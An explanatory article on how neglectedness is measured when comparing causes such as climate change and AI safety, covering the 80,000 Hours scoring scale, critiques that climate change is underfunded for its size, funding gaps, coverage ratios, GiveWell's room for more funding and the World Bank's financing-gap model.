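# Funding gaps and total spending as measures of neglect in climate change and AI safety

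## How neglectedness is used to compare problems

Neglectedness means how little money or attention a global problem already gets. The idea is used most in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money or time would do the most good. They usually weigh it together with the size of a problem and how easy it is to make progress on it. AI safety, which covers research and governance work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems, rates very high on neglectedness, while climate change rates low. But people disagree about whether total spending is the right thing to measure, because a problem can receive a great deal of money and still need far more.

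Existing spending matters to someone deciding where to give $1,000 or work for forty years, because they can't redirect what governments and companies have already committed. They can only choose where to add their own contribution. *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024), from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on doing good through their careers, calls this the question of what to do "on the margin", given how the rest of society spends its resources.

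### Marginal value and diminishing returns

The marginal value of spending is the good done by the next dollar, which can differ a lot from the good done by the average dollar. Suppose a charity vaccinates children in a rural district. Its first $10,000 reaches 1,000 children who live near the clinic, at $10 each. The next $10,000 reaches 500 children in villages a day's drive away, at $20 each. A third $10,000 reaches 100 children in mountain settlements, at $100 each. The charity has now vaccinated 1,600 children for $30,000, or just under $19 each. A donor who relied on that average would expect another $1,000 to reach about 53 children, but at the current $100 per child it would reach ten.

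Each further dollar spent on a problem tends to achieve less than the one before, because people take the best opportunities first. Economists call this diminishing returns. Owen Cotton-Barratt compares it to a gold field in *Prospecting for Gold*, a 2016 talk. The first arrivals pick nuggets off the ground, later ones need shovels, and eventually only large teams with heavy machinery can get anything out. Cotton-Barratt says mass vaccination was once among the best buys in global health, until the Gates Foundation funded much of it and left donors with less cost-effective options. The same applies to people's time, and 80,000 Hours expects the 100,000th person working on an issue to have less impact than the 100th, all else being equal.

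Problems often differ in more than how neglected they are. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* allows that returns might increase at very small scales, though this is more likely within a single organisation than across a whole problem. It also warns that low spending is a good sign only if other people are neglecting the problem for bad reasons. Sometimes they have looked and found nothing worth funding. In an example from Cotton-Barratt, almost nobody works on perpetual motion machines, but that isn't a reason to work on them.

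### The three-factor formula

Holden Karnofsky developed the informal version of the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a grantmaking project that became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. Cotton-Barratt put it into mathematical form in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours adopted that version. EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an entry in the wiki of effective altruism's main discussion site, gives the factors as ratios:

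- **Scale** (or importance) = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- **Solvability** (or tractability) = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- **Neglectedness** = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the ratios together cancels "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources", since each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. This leaves good done per extra dollar, which is the marginal value a donor wants to know. The same calculation works for an extra person instead of an extra dollar.

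The neglectedness ratio is one divided by present spending on a problem. If the problem already receives W dollars, one more dollar raises its resources by the fraction 1/W.

In an imaginary example, solving one percent of a disease would save 10,000 years of healthy life, and a one percent increase in resources would solve 0.05 percent of it. If the world spends $10 million a year on the disease, an extra dollar increases spending by 0.00001 percent. Multiplying 10,000 by 0.05 by 0.00001 gives 0.005 healthy years per dollar, or one healthy year for $200. If spending is $1 billion instead and the other two factors stay the same, the extra dollar is a hundred times smaller as a share of the total, and a healthy year costs $20,000.

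The neglectedness term measures absolute neglectedness, which is how little people spend on a problem in total, regardless of what it would cost to solve. A problem that needs $50 million and one that needs $50 trillion are equally neglected in this sense if each receives $10 million a year. A donor who cares about the difference in cost has to account for it in the solvability term.

Cotton-Barratt's original derivation considers a research problem of unknown difficulty and assumes that the chance of an extra dollar solving it is k/z, where z is everything spent so far and k is a constant. If a solution is worth B, the expected benefit of the dollar is kB/z, where B is scale, k is solvability and 1/z is neglectedness. A later version in the same essay replaces z with annual spending, which most comparisons of problems now use too. The amount of work the problem might still take affects k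 only weakly, through a logarithm.

His example is nuclear fusion, for which he supposes annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion, and a 50 percent chance of success by the time the world has spent a hundred times as much as it has so far. The method gives about $22 of benefit for each extra dollar. If he had guessed ten thousand times instead of a hundred, the result would have fallen only by half, to about $11. If annual spending had been a hundred times higher, the result would have fallen a hundredfold, to 22 cents. In this model, the result is inversely proportional to current spending but much less sensitive to the estimate of how much work remains.

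That is a strong reason to pay attention to spending totals when the model fits, but Cotton-Barratt says it doesn't always fit. It suits problems that a single discovery might largely solve, not the scaling up of measures whose cost-effectiveness is roughly known, such as handing out bednets against malaria. It also doesn't justify working on a problem that is probably impossible or clearly out of reach for now. A good deal of AI safety work is research on problems that a discovery might largely solve. Much climate spending, such as that on solar farms and electric cars, looks more like handing out bednets.

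How strongly low spending favours a problem also depends on the shape of the returns. *Areas of endeavour* (Cotton-Barratt) extends the argument for roughly logarithmic returns from single problems to whole research fields. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of resources produces the same amount of progress, so the second million dollars achieves as much as the second billion. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) shows that if every dollar instead achieves exactly as much as the last, solvability as the formula defines it rises in proportion to spending. The 1/W term falls by the same factor, so the two cancel. The formula still gives the right answer, but low spending is then no argument for adding more.

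They also split the same quantity into two different factors. One is the overall ease of the problem, which is a full solution divided by the total work it would take. The other, which they call leverage, is how much the next unit of work achieves compared with the average unit. A problem can have high leverage even when many people are working on it, if good opportunities remain.

### The 80,000 Hours scoring scale

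Spending on different problems varies so widely that raw ratios are awkward to handle. 80,000 Hours therefore turned each factor into points on a logarithmic scale, on which two extra points mean a factor of ten. Adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying the original numbers, so a reader could simply add the three scores. For neglectedness, 80,000 Hours used these benchmarks:

| Neglectedness score | Direct annual spending | Full-time staff |
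|---|---|---|
| 12 | $100,000 or less | 1 or fewer |
| 10 | $1 million | 10 |
| 8 | $10 million | 100 |
| 6 | $100 million | 1,000 |
| 4 | $1 billion | 10,000 |
| 2 | $10 billion | 100,000 |
| 0 | $100 billion | 1 million |

A problem that receives $100 million a year thus scores six points more than one that receives $100 billion, a thousand times as much. The benchmarks stop at $100 billion, so they don't distinguish that level of funding from $1 trillion. At the other end, the organisation assumed that even an obscure problem gets at least $1 million unless a thorough search showed otherwise.

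Solvability scores ran from 0 to 8. A problem scored 8 if doubling the effort on it would solve all of it, 4 if doubling would solve one percent, and 0 if doubling would solve a hundredth of one percent. Scale scores ran from 0 to 16. A problem scored 12 if solving it would save 100 million years of healthy life annually or cut the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percent. 80,000 Hours described its exchange rates between such different benefits as judgement calls.

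*Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, a post on the EA Forum, describes a rewrite that replaced a qualitative rating of solvability with the current definition. The rewrite also limited the neglectedness count to resources intended to solve the problem. For example, few institutes study how to prevent ageing, but a great deal of general biomedical research helps indirectly, by an amount that is hard to estimate. Leaving that research out makes ageing look more neglected than it is. 80,000 Hours argued that the solvability score makes up for this, since doubling a small dedicated effort won't speed things up much if most progress comes from elsewhere. The correction is sound in principle, but it moves the difficulty from the neglectedness count, which someone can look up, to the solvability score, which someone has to guess.

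The results favoured AI safety. A commenter on the forum post *Climate Change Is Neglected By EA* reported that the 80,000 Hours site at the time gave AI risk a total of 26 and climate change 20. A six-point gap implies that an extra person or dollar does a thousand times as much good on AI risk, but 80,000 Hours did not believe that the true differences were as large as its scores implied. It had reasonable confidence in a ranking when two problems differed by four points or more, and treated a gap of three or fewer as a close call. It also noted that defining a problem narrowly can raise its score. For example, "combating malaria" will usually outscore "global health".

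### How 80,000 Hours treats the framework now

80,000 Hours has since dropped the numerical scores. Arden Koehler, its website director, explained in *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank* that the estimates behind the scores weren't driving the organisation's views and gave "a misleading sense of precision". The organisation now ranks problems by judgement, informed by staff discussion and surveys of outside advisers. Koehler added that the three-factor framework still substantially drives the organisation's views.

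Neglectedness still strongly influences how 80,000 Hours ranks problems. In October 2024 the organisation moved climate change out of its top category, and the first reason it listed was that climate change is much less neglected than the other problems it focuses on. Annual climate finance had passed a trillion dollars. It also cited progress on emissions and a low estimate of the risk of extinction, but conceded that climate change is probably easier to make progress on than some of its top problems. In the same document, 80,000 Hours said that climate change should receive more money than it does. This is consistent with the lower ranking, because a problem can deserve more money from the world as a whole even if a particular donor can do more good elsewhere.

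80,000 Hours has kept AI risk at the top of its ranking since 2016. In 2025 it merged its separate categories into a single ranking, with more entries on dangers from AI (*Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems*). *Our list of the most pressing world problems* places climate change last among the main problems and estimates that fewer than 10,000 people work to reduce risks from AI. Since April 2025 the organisation has not actively investigated problems unrelated to advanced AI, so climate change's rank rests mainly on older research.

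That page also introduces a measure that differs from absolute neglectedness. It describes a "world portfolio", the ideal allocation of resources across all problems, and suggests looking for the problems farthest from their ideal share. Two problems with equal budgets can be at very different distances from the ideal if one ought to have a thousand times more than the other. Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to donate part of their income, likewise defines neglectedness by whether a problem is getting "the response it deserves".

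Cotton-Barratt had noticed the ambiguity by 2016 and preferred to call the 1/W term "uncrowdedness", since people also call a problem "neglected" when they mean that it should get more resources. The example was climate change, which might rank very high on how much the world should spend in total but much lower on how much an extra dollar achieves. Cotton-Barratt thought individuals and small groups should generally use the second measure.

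People outside effective altruism also contrast the two problems. In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, an opinion piece for an Australian ethics centre, Chatonsky (2026) grants that the world's response to climate change is not enough but calls it enormous compared with the response to AI. Those who reason from absolute neglectedness go further and conclude that the next dollar will usually do more good in AI safety. They argue that people have taken far more of the best opportunities in climate work, because climate change already receives more than a trillion dollars a year and AI safety a minute fraction of that.

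## The argument that climate change is underfunded for its size

In an October 2019 critique of 80,000 Hours' 2016 climate change profile, EA Forum contributor Martin Hare Robertson argued that total spending is an odd measure of neglect if some problems cost thousands of times more to deal with than others. The profile gave climate change 2 out of 12 for neglectedness. 80,000 Hours had estimated worldwide spending at $100 billion to $1,000 billion a year but counted only a tenth of it, reasoning that much of the money would have gone to the same things anyway, did not target extreme warming or was badly allocated. The full amount would have scored 0 on the organisation's own benchmarks, so the profile already treated climate change as more neglected than the raw total implied.

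Robertson thought a score of 2 was still too low. He said that scoring by total spending undervalues capital-intensive problems, which need so much investment that $10 billion a year may be far too little. He proposed comparing the total funding needed to solve a problem with its current funding. He also complained that the scoring favours problems where one extra person makes a big difference. He accepted that this matters, but said it misses problems that already have many people working on them and could usefully employ many more.

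His argument, including parts he added the following year, goes roughly like this:

1. Problems differ enormously in what they cost to deal with. Stopping climate change means rebuilding agriculture, transport, energy, manufacturing and the places people live so that they no longer emit greenhouse gases.
2. A sum that would pay for the whole of one problem may therefore cover a sliver of another.
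3. Present efforts on climate change fall far short of what it would take to hold warming to 1.5°C.
4. Because so much remains undone, plenty of good opportunities are left, and extra effort has not yet run into diminishing returns.
5. Climate change is therefore more neglected than its spending total suggests, and more people should work on it.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. For the third, Robertson cited a UN statement that the world had to increase its efforts three- to fivefold, and a forecast of 2.9°C of warming if countries met their existing pledges. The UN figure was about efforts rather than money, so it doesn't directly show how much funding was missing. Few people would deny a shortfall, though.

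The fourth step is the doubtful one. Robertson wrote in his draft of a new profile that the required solution was so large that there was "little evidence of diminishing returns from further effort". But the amount of work remaining doesn't show that it will be as cheap as the work already done. In the earlier vaccination example, the last children cost ten times as much to reach as the first. Robertson did have some direct evidence from the research group Project Drawdown, which listed 80 ways to cut emissions and expected many of them to turn a profit. Profitable measures are an awkward example, though, because investors have a reason to pay for them without a donor's help.

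A reader of the critique objected that the temperature target is largely arbitrary, and that the cost of staying below it matters less than how much temperatures would change if emissions fell.

### Robertson's rescoring

In the first version of his critique, Robertson raised climate change's neglectedness score from 2 to 6. Less than two weeks later, after feedback, he cut it to 4. The revised score, together with a higher solvability score, raised climate change's total from 20 to 24. His first version would have given 26, level with AI risk.

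His two scores imply a tenfold difference in spending, and even a 4 corresponds to only $1 billion a year. Robertson himself cited an estimate of $463 billion for climate investment, so his score had clearly become a judgement about how much was left to do rather than a measure of spending. He gave no rule for turning a shortfall into points. Without one, it is hard to justify a 4 over a 3 or a 6, or to score a second problem consistently.

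### Judging neglect by results

In another forum post, in May 2020, Robertson argued that effective altruists were calling climate change "not neglected" because of the effort going into it, when they should have looked at what the effort had achieved. Global emissions were still rising apart from brief dips during economic shocks, although they had to reach net zero by 2050 to limit warming to 1.5°C. In the comments he described this as "an output metric rather than an input metric". On this view, climate change stops being neglected when the emissions curve starts to flatten.

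He compared the usual approach to telling people not to join the army during a war because it already has lots of soldiers. He allowed that this advice might make sense for one recruit who wonders whether a single soldier matters, but said it is obviously wrong for a whole population that has to win.

Looking at results can show that a problem is poorly served when governments waste most of a large budget, which a spending total would miss. But a lack of progress can have other causes. One reader pointed out that a severe problem that nobody can solve would count as neglected forever, and people would keep working on it and achieve nothing. Another thought that Robertson had the inference backwards, because if a great many people have worked on emissions without changing their trend, that suggests that the easy gains have gone, which is what low neglectedness is supposed to indicate.

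One reader objected to the war comparison, writing that in a just war there is usually one problem that everyone must work together to solve, whereas today there are dozens of "wars", many with far fewer soldiers than climate change. The same reader sketched some arguments for climate work that address what extra effort would achieve, without redefining neglectedness. The problem might be so complicated that cheap opportunities remain despite all the spending. Most of the benefit might come from finishing the last few percent of the job, which would make later work worth more than earlier work. Or the problem might be growing faster than the effort to solve it. The reader wasn't convinced that any of these was true of climate change.

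### The adequacy claim and the priority claim

"Climate change is underfunded" can mean two things. The adequacy claim is that the world should spend more on it in total. The priority claim is that the next dollar, or the next person's career, should go to climate change rather than to something else.

Campaigners mostly argue that climate funding is inadequate for the size of the problem. Greenpeace's *Action needed as UNEP adaptation report exposes climate finance injustice* (2026), a press release from November, calls adaptation needs "woefully underfunded". Adaptation means preparing for the warming that still occurs, for example by building sea walls. Greenpeace wants rich countries to at least triple their support for it by 2035, mainly through grants, and to raise money by taxing oil and gas companies. Its reasons are human survival and the fact that the worst-affected communities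 have contributed little to emissions. Governments may well owe this money, but that doesn't determine how a private donor should use $1,000.

Suppose a coastal city has spent $200 million on flood defences, and each dollar of the next $300 million would prevent $3 of damage. The city is spending too little, and its council should find the extra $300 million. Now suppose a donor can give $1,000 either to the flood defences or to a rural clinic that is short of snakebite antivenom, where each dollar does $20 worth of good. The adequacy claim is true of the flood defences, but the priority claim is false, because the donor's money would do more good at the clinic and should go there.

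The donor might instead be able to fund a campaign to get the council to act. If $1,000 buys a one percent chance that the council spends an extra $1 million, it produces $10,000 of extra spending on average and prevents $30,000 of damage. That is $30 for each dollar donated, more than the clinic offers, if one ignores what the council would otherwise have bought. The priority claim can then be true of flood defences, but only because the campaign prevents so much damage per dollar donated. The missing $300 million is the same with or without the campaign, so it can't explain why the claim is true in one version of the example and not the other.

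Robertson argued that effective altruists underrated climate change, but even on his revised scores an extra dollar would do more good in AI safety. When a commenter on the 2020 post asked whether a score of 24 put climate change below AI risk, slightly above biosecurity and factory farming, and well above nuclear security and global health, Robertson said that sounded about right.

Another argument for prioritising climate change doesn't rely on funding shortfalls. Robertson noted that effective altruists happily look for outstanding projects in global health, which already receives huge sums, and said they could do the same in climate work. A short post on the EA Forum's *Cause prioritization* page generalises the point. Its author considers neglectedness "just a heuristic" for what more resources would achieve, and thinks people should usually assess that directly. For instance, the world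 spends more than $2 trillion on scientific research, yet Open Philanthropy's science programme supported work on computational protein design that later won a Nobel Prize.

Examples like that show that a crowded field can contain excellent opportunities. They don't support the argument from required funding, because people could see that protein design was worth funding without working out how much money science as a whole needs.

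### The funding gap and the coverage ratio

Robertson suggested comparing required funding with present funding, which can be done in more than one way. A problem's funding need is the money said to be required for it. The funding gap is the need minus present spending, in dollars. The coverage ratio is present spending divided by the need, which gives the share of the need already paid for.

For adaptation in developing countries, Greenpeace cites UN figures of $28.2–31.7 billion in international public finance, against needs of $305 billion a year. That finance covers 9 to 10 percent of the needs and leaves a gap of about $275 billion. The figure includes only public money from abroad, so counting spending by the countries themselves or by private companies on the same needs would shrink the gap and raise the percentage.

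The gap and the ratio can rank problems in opposite orders, and both can disagree with absolute neglectedness. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Problem | Present annual spending | Annual funding need | Funding gap | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modernising electricity grids | $800 billion | $1,000 billion | $200 billion | 80% |
| Vaccinating livestock | $100 million | $1 billion | $900 million | 10% |
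| Tracking a rare disease | $50 million | $60 million | $10 million | 83% |

The grids are the most neglected by funding gap, because their shortfall is over two hundred times the livestock programme's. The livestock programme is the most neglected by coverage ratio, since it has a tenth of what it needs while the grids have four fifths. The rare disease ranks first by absolute neglectedness because it gets the least money, although it is almost fully funded.

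The gap is useful to a finance ministry deciding how much to raise. As a measure of neglect, it favours big problems, because even a fifth of a very large need is a large sum. The coverage ratio corrects for size and comes closer to what people usually mean by "underfunded for its size". But it overcorrects as a guide to where to give. A project that has raised $5 of the $100 it needs has a worse ratio than any problem in the table, though it needs only $95 more.

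Errors in the estimate of need also affect the two measures differently. If modernising the grids costs $1,100 billion, ten percent more than in the table, the gap grows by half, to $300 billion, while the ratio falls from 80 to 73 percent. If the livestock programme needs $2 billion instead of $1 billion, its gap roughly doubles and its ratio halves. When present spending is a small part of the need, the gap nearly equals the estimated need and is only as reliable as that estimate.

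A commenter on the EA Forum recently suggested looking at how much has gone into a problem relative to the amount needed to solve it. The commenter writes that climate change has had far more input than AI safety, but that it is unclear whether climate change has had a larger proportion of what it needs.

This doubt is fair, and the spending totals can't resolve it. AI safety's coverage ratio would be one percent if it needed a hundred times its present funding, but 50 percent if it needed only twice as much, and then climate change might well be further from its need. The commenter also seems to mean all spending to date, and comparing annual budgets could give a different result. Much of the past spending on a problem may still be useful, as a solar farm is for decades, while annual figures only show whether this year's spending matches this year's need.

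### The objection that everything is neglected

Another contributor to the EA Forum thinks that measuring distance from an ideal budget is nearly useless for choosing between causes, because charities can say that virtually every cause gets less than it needs. Campaigners like to compare the trillions that climate change needs with the much smaller sum it gets. The contributor says this comparison may be accurate, but that a similar one could be made for malaria, since nobody should die for lack of a $3 bednet. Charitable giving has stayed at around 2 percent of income for decades, so a dollar raised by one charity has normally been taken from another, and the budgets causes would have in an ideal world are a poor guide to dividing the money available.

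Comparing a cause with a better-funded one doesn't help much, because there is nearly always a better-funded one. Americans spend $15 billion a year on ice cream, more than many causes receive. The contributor recommends comparing only the options a donor is choosing between, and making them as specific as possible. Someone interested in climate change might compare work on food systems with work on clean energy. A commenter proposed dropping the word "neglected" altogether and saying instead which option does more good for a given sum.

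The objection that adequacy claims only move money between charities is weaker for climate change than for most causes, because most climate money comes from governments, companies and households. The taxes on oil and gas profits that Greenpeace calls for, for example, would not come out of charitable donations. This answers the objection for climate funding overall, but not for a donor with $1,000, who still has to leave something else unfunded.

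A better reply is that shortfalls differ in degree. Nearly every hospital has a waiting list, but a health minister would want to know which hospitals have a wait of two weeks and which have a wait of two years. Similarly, all causes may fall short of their ideal budgets while some have 80 percent of what they need and others have 5 percent. The coverage ratio can distinguish them even if they are all "underfunded".

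This answers the complaint that the comparison is empty, as long as people work out the need in the same way for each cause, but often they don't. A climate campaigner may count everything it would take to limit warming to 1.5°C, while a bednet charity counts only the nets it could hand out next year. Even within climate change, the choice of goal can make a large difference. If the world spends $2 trillion a year and a looser temperature limit would cost $4 trillion, the coverage ratio is 50 percent. If a stricter limit would cost $8 trillion, the ratio is 25 percent, and climate change looks twice as underfunded.

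## Three meanings of "funding required"

Before anyone can calculate a funding gap or a coverage ratio, they have to decide what the funding need is. People use "funding required" for three different amounts, often without saying which.

Campaigners usually use "funding required" to mean the cost of a target, the spending needed to reach a stated goal such as holding warming to 1.5°C. Economists are more likely to ask about warranted spending, the level beyond which another dollar brings less than a dollar of benefit. Charities and their donors tend to think about usable funding, the amount that existing people and projects could spend well in the near term. It is also called "room for more funding", though people often use that phrase for only the part not yet funded.

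### One problem with three funding needs

Suppose a country has a million homes with lead water pipes, which harm children's brains. Replacing the pipes in one home brings health benefits worth $5,000. The government spends $20 million a year on this, enough for 20,000 city homes at $1,000 each. It has promised to replace every lead pipe within ten years, which means 100,000 homes a year. Of these, 40,000 would be city homes at $1,000 each, 40,000 suburban homes at $3,000, and 20,000 remote farmhouses at $12,000.

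Keeping the promise would cost $400 million a year. But the work on each farmhouse costs $12,000 and brings only $5,000 of benefit, so warranted spending covers only the city and suburban homes, at $160 million a year. The country has just enough trained plumbers to work on 30,000 city homes next year, so it could use only $30 million that year.

| Meaning of "funding need" | Annual need | Funding gap | Coverage ratio |
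|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the target | $400 million | $380 million | 5% |
| Warranted spending | $160 million | $140 million | 12.5% |
| Usable funding | $30 million | $10 million | 67% |

The programme has a twentieth of the money it needs under one meaning of "funding required" and two thirds under another.

Warranted spending is the hardest of the three to estimate, because someone has to put a dollar value on everything the spending achieves, including lives saved. The economist Charles Jones has built a model that attempts this for AI safety. Warranted spending can also be higher than the cost of a target. If the government had promised to replace only the pipes in city homes, its target would cost $40 million a year, but it would still be worth spending $160 million.

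A particular donor may do more good elsewhere even when spending is far below the warranted level, as in the earlier example of the flood defences and the clinic.

Usable funding depends on past spending. The country may be short of plumbers because nobody has paid to train them, in which case the programme's usable funding is low because of neglect. Spending $2 million on training this year could, within a few years, raise the programme's usable funding by many times that amount. A small gap between usable and present funding therefore doesn't show that a problem is nearly solved.

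### How the choice of target changes the answer

Lead pipes look more neglected under a stricter goal, as climate change does under a stricter temperature limit. If the government promises to finish in five years instead of ten, the annual cost doubles to $800 million and the coverage ratio falls from 5 percent to 2.5 percent. But the pipes, plumbers and budget haven't changed, and a donor's $1,000 still pays for the work on one city home and brings $5,000 of benefit.

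The government could also make the problem look less neglected by dropping the farmhouses from its ten-year promise. That would cut the need to $160 million and raise the coverage ratio to 12.5 percent, even though no additional pipes would be replaced.

Governments sometimes tighten a target because they have learned that a problem is worse than they thought. If researchers found that lead was twice as harmful as previously believed, replacing the pipes in each home would bring $10,000 of benefit, and a stricter deadline might be sensible. A donor should then give more because each $1,000 would do twice as much good, which would be true even if the government hadn't changed its deadline.

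Some targets, such as those set by treaty, have authority that doesn't depend on who is measuring neglect. In Paris in 2015, governments agreed to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C, so it is fair to hold them to that goal and ask what meeting it would cost. The treaty is good evidence of what those governments owe, but weaker evidence of what the world ought to spend, because negotiators settle on numbers that enough countries will accept.

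Some targets mark a physical threshold, which gives people a different reason to aim for them. A bridge that crosses nine tenths of a river is useless, so the meaningful figure is the cost of the whole bridge. Measles stops spreading once about 95 percent of people are immune, which protects even those who can't have the vaccine. To check whether a target is a threshold, one can ask what happens if people narrowly miss it. If the country replaces 99 percent of its lead pipes, it gets about 99 percent of the benefit, so 100 percent isn't a threshold. Climate damage mostly grows with each fraction of a degree. Some ice sheets may have thresholds, but nobody has shown that there is one at exactly 1.5°C.

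When a project has a real funding threshold, low coverage can be a reason not to give. If donors have given $1 million towards a $100 million bridge, it will probably never open, and another $1,000 won't change that. The same donation could matter much more if the builders were only a few thousand dollars short.

### GiveWell's room for more funding

GiveWell, which looks for highly cost-effective charities and directs donors' money to them, has based much of its work on usable funding. It defines room for more funding as the sum of the giving opportunities it has found that meet or exceed a cost-effectiveness bar. Items on a charity's wish list count only if GiveWell has assessed them and judged that they meet the bar.

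GiveWell's *Top Charities' Room for More Funding* (2019) describes how staff calculated each charity's funding gap. They took the total the charity believed it could use effectively to run or expand its programmes, and subtracted what they expected it to receive from its regular donors. A charity that could use $50 million and expected $35 million would have a gap of $15 million.

GiveWell then compares the gaps. In one round of recommendations, it listed them separately and estimated how much good filling each would do relative to giving cash to poor people. It recommended $2.9 million for technical assistance to deworming programmes in India, which it rated at more than 20 times as cost-effective as cash. Malaria Consortium's programme to give children preventive malaria drugs had a gap of about $44 million, including about $35 million in Nigeria. GiveWell used this gap as the baseline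 for its remaining decisions and recommended leaving part of it unfilled, even though it considered the organisation very strong and expected the last dollar of the gap to do nearly as much good as the first.

GiveWell doesn't treat every unfilled budget as equally urgent, because the same money can achieve very different amounts. In a post on how the organisation works, Isabel Arjmand compares a programme that saves a life for $50,000 with one that saves a life for $5,000, roughly GiveWell's estimate for its top charities. A million dollars would save 20 lives in the first programme and 200 in the second. Arjmand says both would receive funding in an ideal world. With limited money, a donor should choose the cheaper programme as long as it can still use the donation, even if it already has 95 percent of its budget and the other has 20 percent.

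Room for more funding can change quickly. In July 2022, GiveWell (2022) said that as recently as six months earlier, it had more money than it could spend on opportunities that met its bar. It had planned to carry over about $110 million from 2021. Now it expected to find more good opportunities than it could fund. This was because GiveWell's funding projections had changed and its staff had succeeded in finding places to give, not because global poverty had changed much in six months.

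The funding required also depends on how cost-effective an opportunity must be to count. In September 2026, GiveWell described lowering its cost-effectiveness threshold, which lets more opportunities qualify. It also said that cuts to foreign aid had opened gaps in malaria prevention, HIV treatment and family planning.

Usable funding therefore depends on where someone chooses to set the bar, and lowering it widens the gap, just as tightening a target's deadline does. But the bar sets a minimum for how much good each dollar should do, so a donor who fills part of GiveWell's gap has some idea of what the money will achieve. A donor who knows only that the lead pipe programme is $380 million short of its target doesn't know whether the next $1,000 will go to a city home or towards a farmhouse.

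A gap still hides differences between the opportunities inside it. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Room for more funding* reports Max Dalton and Owen Cotton-Barratt's argument that showing impact as a function of funding is generally clearer and more accurate. For the lead pipes, that would mean listing the benefit per dollar at each level of annual spending: $5 for the first $40 million, $1.67 for the next $120 million, and 42 cents for anything beyond that. A donor could use this list without knowing what the government had promised.

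### The financing gap in development aid

Development lenders have used the cost of a target to work out how much aid poor countries need. World Bank economists would choose a growth rate for a country and calculate how much investment it would take. They then subtracted what domestic saving and private finance could cover, and presented the rest to donors as a "financing gap". William Easterly, then a Bank economist himself, tested the model behind this calculation in *The Ghost of Financing Gap* (1999). He reported that over 90 percent of the Bank's country desk economists used some version of the model.

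The model assumes that a country needs a fixed amount of investment for each extra dollar of annual output, called the incremental capital-output ratio (ICOR). Multiplying the ICOR by the target growth rate gives the share of national income the country must invest. If the ICOR is 3.5 and the target is 7 percent growth, the country must invest 24.5 percent of its income. If it can finance 15 percent itself, the gap is 9.5 percent of national income. A study for Sweden's aid agency used an ICOR of 3 and concluded that Vietnam would have to raise investment from about 20 percent of income to around 30 percent to grow by 9 to 10 percent a year.

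This works only if aid becomes investment and investment produces growth at the assumed rate. Easterly tested the two steps separately.

To test whether aid became investment, he looked at how investment moved with aid in each of 88 countries that received aid between 1965 and 1995. If the model was right, an extra dollar of aid should have come with at least an extra dollar of investment. This held in only six countries, and two of those, Hong Kong and China, received hardly any aid. In 36 countries, investment was significantly lower when aid was higher.

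To test whether investment led to growth, Easterly compared each year's growth with the previous year's investment in 138 countries from 1950 to 1992. He looked for a significant positive relationship that also fitted the model's assumption of proportionality, with an ICOR between 2 and 5. Only Israel, Liberia, Réunion and Tunisia passed. Of these, only Tunisia also passed his other test, and Easterly noted that one success could easily have happened by chance.

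He also calculated that Zambia would have become an industrialised country if all of its aid had gone into investment and the investment had produced the growth the model predicted. Zambia was actually one of the poorest countries in the world, and its investment rate had fallen as aid increased.

The results don't show that aid is useless. A drought, for instance, might reduce investment and attract aid at the same time, which would make aid look bad for investment when it was helping people through a disaster. Easterly accepted this, and said he was testing one model rather than judging aid as a whole. He also tested only the short run, and other researchers had generally found a robust link between investment and growth over longer periods. But the lenders were using the model to set short-run aid requirements, so his tests matched the way they used it.

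Defenders of the model argued that investment was necessary for growth but not sufficient, since a country also needed good policies. Easterly tested this on periods when countries grew by at least 7 percent. With an ICOR of 3.5, only 9 percent of the one-year episodes and 11 percent of the four-year episodes had the "necessary" investment beforehand. Countries that grew this fast had usually done so without the investment the model required.

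Giving more aid to countries with bigger gaps also gives governments an incentive to save less. Donors can demand that a government save more, but it may not believe that they would cut off its aid if it refused.

Easterly suspected that the model remained in use partly because it was an easy way to produce an aid figure and justify it as necessary. Later authors disagreed about what to do with the model. *Foreign Aid, Conditionality and Ghost of the Financing Gap* defends the lenders on the grounds that they use such estimates flexibly, as a basis for discussions with donors and recipient countries. *Exorcism of the Ghost* accepts that the old model fails and proposes a different growth model for measuring the gap.

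The defence has some merit, because donors have to start their discussions somewhere, and Easterly acknowledged that they also used their own judgement. But a figure used mainly to start a negotiation isn't much of a guide to how underfunded one country is compared with another. A better growth model could give more accurate gaps, but it would have to predict how aid affects investment as well as how investment affects growth.

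Some cost estimates are more reliable than this one, because it is easier to predict how many pipes a plumber can replace than how fast an economy will grow. But if the government cuts its pipe budget whenever a foreign donor contributes, donors can pay the full $380 million and still not get every pipe replaced.

### UN humanitarian appeals

The United Nations publishes a coverage ratio for its humanitarian appeals. Each year, its Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) estimates how many people need help, decides with aid agencies how many to target, and adds up the cost of the agencies' plans. OCHA's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025) estimated that 239 million people needed help. It asked for $33 billion to help 135 million of them, and set out a priority plan to help 87 million for $23 billion.

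In December 2026, the Associated Press reported that donors had covered 46 percent of that year's appeal, which had grown to $35 billion during the year (Noovo Info, *L'ONU a besoin de 37 milliards $ US pour faire face aux crises humanitaires*, 2026). Reuters reported about 71 percent (Al-Monitor, *UN raises 2027 aid appeal to $37 billion as Ebola, El Niño fuel needs*, 2026). Reuters didn't give the total it was measuring against, but the two agencies were probably describing the same money, since 46 percent of $35 billion is about $16 billion, which is 70 percent of the $23 billion priority plan.

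Something similar had happened in 2025, when the United States and other donors cut aid sharply. According to OCHA's *Inter-Agency Coordinated Appeals* (2025), donors had given $5.96 billion by the end of June, or 13.5 percent of the $44 billion required. OCHA also set out a $29 billion plan for only the most urgent needs, and the same donations covered 21 percent of it. UN aid chief Tom Fletcher warned in the foreword to OCHA's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2025* (2025) that "our appeal for less money does not mean that there are less needs". He said the original plan was still valid and donors should fund all of it.

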